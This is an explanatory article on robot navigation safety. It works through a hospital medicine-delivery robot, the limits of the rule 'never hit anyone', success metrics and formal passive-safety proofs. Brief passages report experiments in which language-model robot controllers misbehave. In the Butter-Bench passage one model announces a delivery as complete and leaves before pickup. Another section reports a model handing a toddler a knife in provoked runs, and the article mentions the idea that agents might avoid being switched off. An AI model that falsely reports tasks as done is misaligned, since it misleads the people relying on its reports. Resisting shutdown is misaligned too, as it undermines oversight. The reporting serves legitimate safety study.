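# Robot navigation among people: its place in larger tasks and why its safety is hard to specify

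## How a robot moves and what a safety specification says

Robot navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with how a robot chooses a movement to a goal place and carries it out. A robot here is any machine that moves itself under computer control, such as a driverless car, robot vacuum cleaner, warehouse carrier or humanoid. According to *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), two museum guides, RHINO in Bonn in 1997 and MINERVA in Washington in 1998, were among the first robots to navigate around ordinary visitors, and they did so for weeks at a time. Their software treated the visitors as obstacles that would not react.

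A robot that shares a corridor with people can hurt them, so someone has to define safe movement. A safety specification is a definition precise enough to decide whether any given movement was safe. Everyday phrases are rarely that precise. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) note in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that even "a robot should not collide with obstacles" is ambiguous, since a reader could take it to allow a collision when the alternative is worse. It also doesn't settle who is at fault when a person runs into a robot that is standing still in a corner. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed stricter definitions, but these disagree about cases like that one.

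The surroundings strongly affect which candidate looks sensible. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, lists self-driving cars on public roads, delivery robots on pavements and in hospital corridors, and cleaning and logistics robots in public buildings and warehouses. A road has lanes, signals and written rules about who goes first, and cars drive fast enough to kill. A pavement has almost no such rules, and a robot there meets toddlers, dogs and people looking at their phones. In a warehouse, the owner can train the staff, paint lanes on the floor and close an aisle, but the machines are heavy. One pallet carrier from Mobile Industrial Robots weighs 244 kg, carries another 1,350 kg and drives at 1.2 m/s. Hospitals have trained staff, but also visitors and patients, some of whom cannot step aside. A home has stairs, clutter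 and pets, and usually no one whose job is to watch the robot.

### The medicine robot

A hospital robot that brings medicine from the pharmacy to a ward might weigh 40 kg and drive at up to 1.5 m/s. At full speed it would have about a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy of the fully loaded pallet carrier, which is still enough to knock over someone on crutches.

These figures are ordinary. In *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot*, Dei, Gandah and colleagues (2026) describe HOSBOT, a robot they tried out in three European hospitals. It is a cart on a commercial base. The base weighs 30 kg and has a payload of 50 kg and a speed of 1.5 m/s, according to the maker's datasheet, Robotnik's *RB-1 BASE* (2021). The errand is ordinary too. Six delivery robots in two Moscow hospitals made more than 4,500 deliveries in three months, 1,170 of them on pharmacy routes, according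 to the city's news agency, Агентство «Москва», in *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026). Someone still has to load such a robot, take the medicine out at the ward and wipe the machine down after an infectious load, as Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) point out in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*.

Most of the people the robot passes are bystanders, meaning they neither ordered its task nor agreed to its presence.

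### One control cycle

The robot moves by repeating a short loop many times a second. Suppose it is halfway down a corridor when a visitor steps out of a side room four metres ahead.

A robot first senses its surroundings. A laser scanner sweeps a beam through one horizontal plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, so it detects only the thin legs of a table. HOSBOT therefore also carries a depth camera, which detects things above that plane.

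HOSBOT's software then estimates the robot's position. It keeps many guesses, compares each with the stored map, the latest scan and the wheels' rotation, and favours those that fit. The estimate is accurate to within a few centimetres. The sensor readings also give the visitor's position and, over several scans, speed and direction.

The visitor will have moved by the time the robot gets there, so the robot next predicts where the visitor will be. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. Mavrogiannis and colleagues stress that a robot does not know where the visitor is going. It therefore has to predict, and to replan often when the prediction turns out wrong.

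Planning usually happens at two scales. A global planner searches the map for a route to the pharmacy, and a local planner works out the next few metres of movement around obstacles the sensors have just detected. HOSBOT's planners treat each obstacle as bigger than it is, adding 0.5 m around it on the map of the whole site and 0.8 m on the map of the nearest ten metres. The wider margin allows for objects that the scanner detects only in part, such as those table legs.

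Finally, a controller converts the plan into a speed for each wheel, the motors turn, and the loop starts again. In some newer robots, a foundation model, which is a large model that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks, performs one or more of these stages.

The robot keeps moving while the loop runs. Martín Rico, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *EasyNav*, measured the delay on a small indoor robot. While it drove towards a goal, they replaced its laser readings with a fixed value that meant "blocked" and timed how long the software took to issue a stop command. In twenty runs each, their software averaged 33 milliseconds and Nav2, the most widely used navigation package for the same platform, averaged 377. The onboard computer was a Raspberry Pi, which is cheap and slow. On a more powerful computer outdoors, the delays fell to 8 and 71 milliseconds.

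At 1.5 m/s, the medicine robot would travel 5 cm during the shorter indoor delay and 57 cm during the longer one, which lasts 377 milliseconds. If the visitor is walking towards it at 1.1 m/s, the gap between them closes by nearly a metre during the longer delay, before the brakes begin to act.

### State, trajectory, constraint and objective

The robot's state is everything about it at one instant that affects what it can do next: its position, heading and speed. "Three metres from the pharmacy door, facing it, at 1.5 m/s" describes a state. A robot at rest half a metre from a wall is safe. If the same robot is heading for the wall at 1.5 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s every second, it needs about 56 cm to stop, so it can no longer stop before hitting the wall. Derajić's central point about safe motion is that the distance to the nearest obstacle does not determine whether the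 robot can still avoid it.

A path is a line on the floor. A trajectory is a path with times attached, for instance passing the linen cupboard after four seconds and reaching the door after six. One trajectory can be safe and another along the same path unsafe, depending on where the robot is when the visitor crosses.

A constraint is a condition that must always hold, such as "the robot's body never overlaps a person's body" or "speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s". An objective is a quantity to maximize or minimize, such as the time it takes the medicine to reach the ward.

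Mavrogiannis and colleagues put the pieces together in a formal definition of navigation. Lightly simplified, the robot looks for the path τ that solves:

minimise c(τ), subject to
- A(τ(t)) does not overlap C_obs, for every t from 0 to 1
- τ(0) = q
- τ(1) = g

Here c is the objective, such as travel time or smoothness. A(τ(t)) is the patch of floor that the robot covers at the point τ(t), with t running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and C_obs is the floor that fixed obstacles cover. The last two lines put the start at q and the finish at the goal g. Navigation among people adds a second weighted term that penalizes things like crowding someone's personal space, and a constraint that the robot must not overlap other people along their predicted paths. Because the constraint relies on predictions, a trajectory can satisfy every line of the formula and still run into a visitor who unexpectedly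 turns around.

It also matters a great deal whether a requirement is a constraint or part of the objective. If a collision only adds a penalty to the objective, a large enough saving of time can outweigh it, which a constraint would prevent. But a constraint can also leave the robot without a valid path. When the visitor stops to talk in the pharmacy doorway, no path meets all the conditions, and the formula doesn't specify what the robot should do instead. Designers have to add that separately, and most of them make the robot stop.

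### Why safety needs progress

The obvious specification for the medicine robot is "never hit anyone". A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies it perfectly. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), a study of robots that follow a series of marked points, puts it this way: a motionless robot is technically safe but *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019)

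 counts it as "neither live nor useful because it never reaches its goal". "Live" is a term from computer science for a system in which something good eventually happens. For a robot the good thing is arrival, and the plainer word for the requirement is progress: the robot must eventually reach its goal. A useful specification has to contain both.

An observer can see a robot violate the requirement not to collide, but can never be sure that it has violated the requirement to arrive eventually, because even after an hour in the corridor it might still set off. A hospital therefore needs to set a deadline. In their simulation of a hospital's transport requests, Siwek and Świetlicka assume deadlines of 35 minutes for medication and 25 minutes for specimens.

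A specification also cannot demand progress unconditionally. If a porter leaves a bed across the only corridor, the robot cannot reach its goal, however good its software. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to establish both safety and progress, but they prove progress only for stated circumstances. Their progress result is also weaker than their safety result. Safety has to hold for every movement that their model of the robot allows, whereas progress requires only that some way to the goal exists.

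Robots sometimes fail to make progress in practice. In HOSBOT's trials, 2 of 17 runs in Łódź and 1 of 20 in Madrid failed because path planning broke down in front of an obstacle, while all 15 runs in a busy logistics area in Utrecht reached their destinations. A robot stopped in front of an obstacle avoids collisions but doesn't complete its delivery. Caution also slows the robot when it does arrive. Dei and colleagues capped the speed at 0.6 m/s in the first two hospitals for safety and raised it to 1.1 m/s in Utrecht, where the robot still needed 2 minutes 51 seconds for a job that people did in 1 minute 40 seconds.

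### Three ways to go wrong

If the medicine robot is involved in some harm, there are three places to look for the cause. Later sections group their cases by these places.

A safety specification may omit something that matters. Even if all its sensors work and it obeys the rule "never hit anyone", a hospital robot might stop for a visitor, as it should, but block the door of the resuscitation room and delay the emergency team by ten seconds. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from household robots. Placing a soft toy on a hot stove is dangerous, yet it need not break any limit on distance or force.

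A robot can also fail when its specification is right, because it perceives the world wrongly. For example, if the scanner's beam passes beneath the raised footrest of a wheelchair, the map shows free floor and the robot drives into the footrest. Wrong predictions are the same kind of error, since they give the robot a false picture of the next few seconds.

In other cases, both are right but the robot fails to comply. It detects the visitor and its software commands a stop, but it keeps moving because a brake is worn or the floor is wet. The same happens if the stop command comes a third of a second late. The stalled runs in Łódź and Madrid also belong here, as failures to make progress, if the obstacles were where the robot located them and there was a way around them.

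Car makers work with a similar division. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) is devoted to hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Its introduction lists failures, insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies as sources of risk. The match is not exact, because a performance insufficiency can lie in the planning software as well as in the sensors.

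The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better scanner, for example, would not help the robot outside the resuscitation room. The specification is at fault if the harm would have happened even if the robot had perceived everything correctly and done exactly what the specification required. Otherwise, the cause is faulty perception or a failure to follow the specification, and an accident can easily involve both.

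The wording of a specification can change how a failure is classified. If the robot hits a footrest that its scanner missed, it has still met the specification "Stay 0.8 m away from everything the scanner detects", so the fault would lie in the specification. The same collision violates "Stay 0.8 m away from everything that is there", and the fault then lies with the scanner. The first version is far easier for an engineer to guarantee, but the person in the wheelchair has reason to care only about the second.

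## Navigation as a subgoal of larger tasks

When a hospital sends a robot to the pharmacy, the goal is to get medicine to the ward. Being at the pharmacy is a subgoal, meaning a state that the robot must reach to complete a larger task. Much of what makes a movement acceptable depends on the errand, including its deadline and the patient who needs the medicine. This information tends to get lost when a planner breaks the errand into movements, each defined only by its destination.

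### Why movement keeps recurring

The argument that nearly every physical task includes a movement step rests on two premises. The first is that the things a task involves are usually in different places, as when the medicine is in the pharmacy and the patient is on the ward. The second is that a body can act only on what it can reach, which is about a metre for a typical robot arm. Together, these premises imply that something has to move, though it need not be the robot.

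Factories and warehouses make use of that gap. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes arms that weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arms stay in place because the production line brings the frames to them. Amazon's Vulcan, another fixed arm, picks goods out of shelving units that low wheeled robots carry to its station. Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. Each of these tasks still includes a movement step, but the company has assigned it to a conveyor, another machine or a person.

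The argument therefore needs a third premise, that nobody has arranged for the things to be brought to the robot. This is usually true in buildings designed for other purposes. Homes have no system for doing this. Some hospitals send medicine through pneumatic tubes, which removes the need for a robot on those routes, but a tube connects only fixed stations and cannot carry a bag of linen.

Benchmarks give a rough idea of how often larger tasks include navigation. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of 32 multi-step kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa365 benchmark require a robot to move between work areas as well as handle objects. A robot could do the other 12 from one spot. Because benchmark designers choose their tasks, the share may not be the same in actual housework.

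Many tasks require a robot to move, so the hazards of movement arise even in robots whose buyers don't think of them as vehicles. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one robot that cleans a park and another that cleans a pedestrian underpass, and both kept meeting bystanders.

### Who sets the subgoal

In most robots, the movement subgoal is an explicit instruction. An engineer writes "go to the pharmacy" into a delivery routine, or planning software derives it from the order. Other software can then check the destination against a list of permitted places before the robot moves.

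A system can also adopt a subgoal that nobody gave it. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled a small wheeled robot that had to deliver butter. One model, Claude Opus 4.1, turned back and forth to get a better view of some packages, lost its bearings and decided to return to base, abandoning the task. On other occasions a model noticed stairs and drove closer to photograph them as a warning. The idea was sensible, but nobody had checked it, and the robot went over the edge.

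In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for a more ambitious version of this idea, that sufficiently capable agents with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Navigation's recurrence across tasks is weak evidence for that thesis, because ordinary robots navigate when their designers or planners direct them to. The difference between assigned and self-adopted subgoals matters in practice, because a check on destinations catches a self-adopted subgoal only if the system has to request every movement through the channel being checked. A network that converts camera images directly into wheel speeds may never output a destination, so an observer can only infer one from where the robot drives.

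### How planners represent a movement step

The simplest way to represent navigation is as a shortest-path problem. The software divides the map into cells, gives each cell a weight and looks for the route with the lowest total weight. The standard algorithm, A*, repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the weight so far and h is an estimate of the weight still to come. If h never exceeds the true remaining weight, A* finds the route with the lowest total weight.

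The route a robot chooses depends on what its designer counts. Suppose the medicine robot can take a 60 m service corridor or a 45 m route that includes 20 m of waiting room. If every metre counts as 1, the robot takes the route through the waiting room. If a metre among waiting patients counts as 2, that route totals 25 + 40 = 65 and the robot takes the corridor.

A movement also takes time, and a planner may want to treat all of it as one step. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced a way to do this in 1999, which they called options. An option has three parts:

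- a set of states in which it may start
- a policy, which is a rule that selects an action in each state
- an end condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

The option "go to the pharmacy" could start whenever the robot is off its charger and knows its position. Its policy would be the control cycle of sensing, predicting, planning and steering. It would end within half a metre of the pharmacy hatch, but also if the battery fell below 20% or the robot lost its position. A planner can then choose between whole options by comparing their expected rewards:

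r(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

Here s is the state in which option o starts, r₁ to rₖ are the rewards at each of the k steps it lasts, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the designer has attached a negative reward to startling a patient, the planner takes that into account before it picks the option, but events with no reward attached don't affect its choice.

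Task-and-motion planning combines choosing a sequence of actions with finding paths through the building. A task planner has a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects. For example, loading medicine requires the robot to be at the pharmacy and results in the medicine being on its tray. Delivering it requires the robot to be at the ward with the medicine on the tray. The planner searches for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when that action begins. It adds movement steps even if the user specifies none, because no other action can make "the robot is at the pharmacy" true. A motion planner then looks for a trajectory for each movement. If it finds none, perhaps because a bed blocks the corridor, the task planner tries a different sequence.

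"At the pharmacy" does not describe precisely enough where the robot should be. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) describes a simulated agent that followed the instruction "Go to the table" but then could not pick up a remote control because the remote was on the other side of the table. The agent's most common navigation failure was stopping in a position that satisfied the instruction but was wrong for the next action.

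### Benchmark tasks and their score

Researchers compare navigation systems on a few standard tasks. In point-goal navigation the target is a pair of coordinates, and in object-goal navigation it is a kind of object, such as a chair. In vision-and-language navigation the system follows a description of a route, such as "go past the lifts and stop at the second door". A run normally counts as a success if the robot stops within a set distance of the target. In Room-to-Room, a 2018 benchmark for vision-and-language navigation, that distance is three metres, so the medicine robot could stop across the corridor from the hatch and still succeed.

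The usual score is success weighted by path length (SPL), which Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of runs. Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. If the shortest path is 40 m and the robot arrives after 50 m, the run scores 0.8. If eight out of ten runs score 0.8 and the other two fail, the SPL is 0.64.

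SPL measures distance and ignores time, so a robot can stand still for ten minutes on the way without lowering its score. SPL also has no term for people, so a robot that takes the shortest path scores 1 even if it squeezes past a patient on crutches, and would score less if it swung wide to leave room. Other researchers have proposed metrics that also count people's comfort.

### From "bring the medicine" to a function call

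Many newer robots use a language model as the task planner. As Kim and colleagues explain, early systems of this type gave the model a fixed library of skills, such as moving to a location or grabbing an object, and the model translated an instruction into a sequence of them. "Bring the medicine to ward 4" might become:

- `move-to(pharmacy)`
- `wait-for(loading)`
- `move-to(ward-4)`
- `notify(nurse)`
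- `wait-for(pickup)`
- `move-to(charger)`

A connecting program checks that the first skill exists, looks up "pharmacy" in a table of named places and passes the coordinates to the navigation software. When the robot arrives or gives up, the program reports the result to the model as text, and the model can revise the rest of the plan.

A robot can fail before it starts moving because it has not turned a verbal instruction into coordinates. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) classifies a set of failures in systems where a vision-language model chose the navigation target. In 83% of these failures the target remained unresolved, and in the other 17% the model produced no valid target or no working planner code.

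Speed is one reason for delegating whole movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints takes about 83 commands a second, whereas a language model can issue only 0.2 to 0.4, even without extended reasoning. At 0.4 decisions a second, the medicine robot would travel 3.75 m between decisions. Faster software therefore has to do the steering, using only the information passed to it in the call.

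The call `move-to(pharmacy)` gives the navigation software only a destination. It doesn't specify urgency, so the robot will take the same route at the same speed for an antidote as for tomorrow's vitamins. Nor does it specify the load, although an open tray of glass vials needs gentler turns than a box of bandages. The sensors detect people nearby, but unless a designer has added a way to distinguish them, the software treats both a nurse running to an emergency and a visitor looking for the café as moving obstacles. The call also sets no acceptable delay, so the software has no basis for deciding whether to wait at a blocked door or take a route through another floor.

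A designer can add some of this information, for example `move-to(pharmacy, deadline=35min, max-speed=0.8)`. Someone has to think of each addition, and it helps only if the navigation software can act on it. In the butter experiments, the models sent the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. That worked for stairs, but Sharrock and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such constraint for a more complex robot.

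Some errands are dangerous even though no single movement in them is. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A robot could make that delivery without touching anything on the way, because the danger is in what it carries and to whom. The experiments aimed to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in normal use. The same models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the situations in text, which suggests that they knew not to give a toddler a knife but didn't always recognise the situation through the robot's sensors.

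### Where the errands fail

By late 2026, reaching the right place was often easier for a robot than handling the objects there. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to the goal without moving a package. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Rivière and Denain found that autonomous robots are already used commercially to deliver food and move goods in warehouses, while most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the laboratory.

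The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 simulated household tasks, provides similar evidence. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) analyzes the entries' failures and reports more problems with handling objects than with navigation. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team attributes its failure on most of the tasks it never completed to one step that demanded great precision or to a strict order of actions. The team also found a handling fault that affects navigation, in which an arm gets stuck, the system doesn't detect it, and the robot can no longer drive safely.

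Wang and colleagues offer the clearest breakdown of failures. Their robot used a vision-language-action model, a network that converts camera images and an instruction directly into motions. The robot completed 80% of single tasks but only 19 of 100 longer ones that involved moving around. They classified each of the 81 failures by the earliest error from which the robot never recovered, attributing 21% to task planning, 26% to navigation and positioning, and 53% to handling objects. In many of the navigation failures, the robot reached the right part of the kitchen but stopped where its arm could not do the job.

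These shares count only the first error, so they understate errors that come later. A robot that parks in the wrong place, for example, fails before it could drop the cup. Adding a check on the robot's position and a way to correct it raised success from 29% to 40%, the largest gain from any of the additions. Cases of poor positioning fell from 11 to 1, and handling errors made up a larger share of the remaining failures. With all the additions, success reached 47%.

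Navigation itself is still hard in cluttered homes. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, four vision-language-action models failed 3,748 of 7,500 runs. Every failed run used all 500 of its allowed control steps, and in some of them the robot had touched no obstacle. In *LIVIN* (2026), a benchmark built from digital copies of lived-in homes, one navigation method got stuck behind something and failed to recover in 69% of its failed runs. Berman and colleagues set eleven tasks, including mazes and finding the way home from memory, for a four-legged robot with a ready-made gait. The best model scored 54 out of 100.

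A robot can also reach its destination and still fail to make the delivery. Sharrock and colleagues split the butter errand into parts and ran each part five times per model. The table gives the average completion rates for six models from 2025 and for three people who operated the same robot remotely.

| Part of the errand | Models | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drive to the entrance and find the packages | 63% | 100% |
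| Work out which bag holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
| Cover a long route in hops of at most 4 m | 20% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms the pickup | 10% | 67% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where to | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 100% |

On the long route, the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the goal, even through walls. The two lowest scores had little to do with driving. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. A navigation benchmark would have counted that trip as a success. Five runs per model is a small sample and newer models are much stronger, so the exact percentages matter less than the kind of mistake.

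### Six legs at 95%

A delivery that needs several movements can fail at any of them. Suppose the medicine robot drives from its charger to the pharmacy, then to the lift, the ward door, the nurses' station, back to the lift and home. If each of these six legs succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole errand succeeds about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). To complete 95% of its errands, the robot would need to succeed on about 99.1% of legs.

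The drop from 80% to 19% that Wang and colleagues measured is about what multiplying the success rates of the individual steps would produce. Seven steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed 21% of the time if they were independent, and the tasks had between 2 and 15 steps. However, the improvement from repositioning the robot shows that the steps were not independent, because where the robot ended one step affected whether it could succeed at the next.

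Retrying failed legs can make the errand much more likely to succeed. If the robot can retry each failed leg once with the same odds, each leg succeeds 99.75% of the time and the errand 98.5%. But a retry has the same odds only if the cause of the failure was temporary, like a visitor in the doorway. A bed parked across the corridor will probably block the second attempt too.

Small risks to people accumulate in the same way. If a robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance of knocking into someone on each leg, a hospital that ran 1,000 six-leg errands would have a 45% chance of at least one collision. A failure rate that looks negligible for a single movement may therefore be unacceptable when the movement is repeated this often.

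### Negative side effects

A goal that specifies only the destination leaves out everything that happens on the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the general problem negative side effects. In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the objective covers only the box, it includes no penalty for knocking over the vase, and the robot will do so whenever that is quicker. The philosophy of mind blog Conscious Entities (2016) summarises a parallel case from the same paper, in which an office cleaning robot works faster by knocking over vases.

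This can happen without any hostility or malfunction. Two trajectories that reach the pharmacy at the same moment get the same score, even if one of them forces a patient to jump aside. If that trajectory is a second faster, it scores higher. This differs from cases in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward to score well without doing the task, because here the robot does fetch the medicine.

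One remedy that Amodei and colleagues discuss is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings:

score = task reward − λ · d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the hospital with the robot at work, s′ is the state it would have been in if the robot had done nothing, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets how much that difference matters. If s were compared with the state before the errand instead, a nurse who moved a chair would lower the robot's score, and the robot would have a reason to stop her.

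The formula leaves the hardest decisions to the designer. The designer has to define d so that breaking a vase counts for more than making a visitor wait three seconds, and so that delivering medicine to the ward does not count as damage. The weight λ also has to be large enough that the robot avoids the vase, but not so large that its best policy is to stay on the charger.

Amodei and colleagues were also optimistic because side effects may be more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is carrying medicine or linen. Navigation is a good candidate for a shared definition of safety, because so many errands involve the same kind of movement that one definition might serve them all. Each errand would still need its own rules, since the shared definition could not account for urgency or for what is on the tray. The obvious first rule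 for movement is that the robot must not hit anyone.

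## Safety as the absence of collisions

"Never hit anyone" is easy to express mathematically. If p is the robot's position and o is the nearest point of any other body, the rule is |p − o| > 0 at every moment. A robot can check this with each laser scan.

But the condition can hold until the instant of impact, even when the robot is already too close to a wall to stop. Suppose the medicine robot is loaded and on a polished floor, so it can slow by at most 1.5 m/s each second. If it is driving at full speed half a metre from the end wall of a corridor too narrow to turn in, it will hit the wall at about 0.87 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

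In 2003, Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama called this kind of state an inevitable collision state, meaning one from which every available action ends in a collision. To avoid collisions, a robot has to stay out of these states as well, so it has to look further ahead than the next scan.

Avoiding collisions with walls is fairly simple because walls don't move. A visitor walking at 1.6 m/s, however, is faster than the medicine robot and can follow it into a corner and walk into it. If the robot has to allow for everything such a visitor might do, almost every state is an inevitable collision state and no software can satisfy the rule.

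A designer can respond by assuming that people behave sensibly or by having the robot guarantee less. Mitsch and colleagues mostly do the latter. They accept that collisions may happen and look for definitions of safety under which the robot is never to blame for one.

### Four definitions

Static safety requires the robot to avoid collisions only with things that never move. The robot is to blame for every such collision because the obstacle was stationary. This definition is reasonable for an empty building at night, but it stops being useful when a visitor steps out of a side room.

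Passive safety guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if contact occurs. The other party may move in any direction and turn at any time, provided it stays below a known top speed V. Formally, whenever the robot's speed is not zero, the distance between the two, |p − o|, is greater than zero. A visitor can still walk into the robot after it has stopped. If every robot and person in the building followed this rule, there would be no collisions, because a collision needs at least one moving body.

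Passive safety is weak because it doesn't restrict where the robot stops. The medicine robot could drive out of a side room, stop in front of a porter who is pushing a heavy bed, and be at rest when the bed hits it. It would have followed the rule even though the porter never had a chance to stop. Mitsch and colleagues describe such a robot as going "kamikaze".

Passive friendly safety, which Kristijan Maček and colleagues proposed in 2009, rules this out. The robot must stop early enough to leave the other party room to brake. This takes two more assumptions, that the other party reacts within a time τ and that it can then lose at least b′ of speed every second. The other party needs τV + V²/(2b′) of room, which is the distance it covers before reacting plus its braking distance. The definition requires only that the other party can stop in time, so if the porter has enough room and keeps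 walking anyway, the porter is to blame.

These definitions all assume that the robot can detect where everyone is, which isn't true if its only scanner points forwards. Passive safety may also force the robot to stop when someone is close behind it, although driving on would increase the distance between them. Mitsch and colleagues therefore add passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for what is inside its field of view. The robot must always be able to stop before it leaves the area that was in view when it chose its current curve, because something may be standing just beyond the edge. Under this definition, if someone comes from outside that area and runs into the robot, that person is to blame.

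This definition suits a road with lanes, where a driver can easily tell where the vehicle in front is going and what is visible from it, but it suits a ward corridor less well. It is also weaker than passive safety, so the four definitions are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest.

### How much room the robot needs

To follow the passive rule, the robot must stay far enough from a visitor to stop in time. The worst case on a straight line is a visitor who walks directly at the robot. Let s be the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its greatest acceleration, ε the longest time between its decisions, and V the visitor's top speed.

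- In the worst case, the robot has just decided to speed up and cannot change its mind for ε seconds. It covers sε + Aε²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of s + Aε.
- It then brakes to a stop, which takes another (s + Aε)/b seconds and (s + Aε)²/(2b) metres.
- The visitor keeps walking the whole time and covers V(ε + (s + Aε)/b) metres.

Adding the three distances and collecting terms gives the room that the robot needs:

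d > s²/(2b) + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

The term s²/(2b) is the robot's braking distance from its current speed, and Vs/b is how far the visitor walks while the robot brakes. The remaining terms come from the delay before the robot reacts.

At top speed, the medicine robot has s = 1.5 m/s, b = 1.5 m/s² and A = 0, since it cannot go any faster. With ε = 0.2 s and V = 1.6 m/s, the formula gives 0.75 + 1.6 + 0.62, or about 3 m. For a stationary obstacle, V is zero and the formula gives 1.05 m, so nearly two thirds of the 3 m allows for the possibility that the visitor keeps walking.

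Solving the formula for speed gives the fastest safe speed for a given amount of room. If a visitor is 1 m away, the robot must slow to about 0.48 m/s. At 32 cm or less, no speed above zero is safe. With the same brakes and reaction time, a robot moving at 0.6 m/s, the cap in two of HOSBOT's hospital trials, would need 1.2 m of room.

Slow software increases the distance a robot needs. With the 377 ms delay that Martín Rico and colleagues measured for Nav2 on a small computer, the medicine robot would need 3.5 m instead of 3 m.

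The passive friendly distance is the passive distance plus τV + V²/(2b′). If a visitor reacts within τ = 0.75 s and can then brake at b′ = 2 m/s², this adds 1.84 m. The table compares the definitions at full speed, at half speed, and at full speed on a wet floor that halves the robot's braking.

| Definition | 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m/s, wet floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Static | 1.05 m | 0.34 m | 1.80 m |
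| Passive | 2.97 m | 1.46 m | 5.32 m |
| Passive friendly | 4.81 m | 3.30 m | 7.16 m |

Halving the robot's speed roughly halves the passive distance but shortens the passive friendly distance by only a third, because the visitor still needs the same distance to stop. The robot would have to stop at least 1.84 m from anyone who might be walking towards it, which is hard in a corridor 2.5 m wide.

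The formula can overestimate the necessary distance in other ways too. To keep the arithmetic manageable, Mitsch and colleagues measure the gap along the two axes of the map and use the larger value. If a visitor approaches diagonally, the robot may have to keep up to 41% more distance than it needs. The basic formula also does not account for the shape of the robot's path. In their example, a robot circles at 4 m/s on a radius of about 32 cm. It never gets more than 64 cm from where it started, but the formula reserves 4 m for one second of driving. For such cases, they provide a second test that measures the obstacle's distance from the robot's actual curve.

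### What the theorem prover established

The derivation above covers only a straight, head-on approach. Mitsch and colleagues extended it to curved paths with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous physical movement.

The model is a loop. First, the other party picks any velocity up to V. The robot may then always brake, may stay put if it is already at rest, and may accelerate along a new curve only if the gap exceeds the distance in the formula. Both parties then move for up to ε seconds, and the loop starts again.

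The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every pass through the loop. For passive safety, the invariant is that a moving robot's gap is larger than s²/(2b) + Vs/b, so the robot can always stop in time. If it finds no safe new curve, it can brake along the old one. The researchers had to supply the invariants, but KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

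The proof shows that the robot is safe in every run of the model, while a simulation can show this only for the runs that someone tried. Because the proof uses symbols in place of numbers, it holds for every choice of speed, braking and reaction time. It also holds for any software that chooses the robot's movements, including a neural network, as long as something checks each choice against the formula and brakes when the check fails.

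Mitsch and colleagues proved further versions for imperfect robots. If the robot's estimate of its position may be wrong by up to 5 cm, it has to add 5 cm to the distance. If its speed reading may be wrong, it has to assume the highest speed consistent with the reading. If its brakes may deliver only part of the braking it commands, it has to plan for the weakest braking they may deliver, as in the table's last column.

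The simplest of their progress results concerns a robot that drives along a straight line to a marked point with nothing in its way. They proved that it can reach a zone around the point and that it will never overshoot it, provided that

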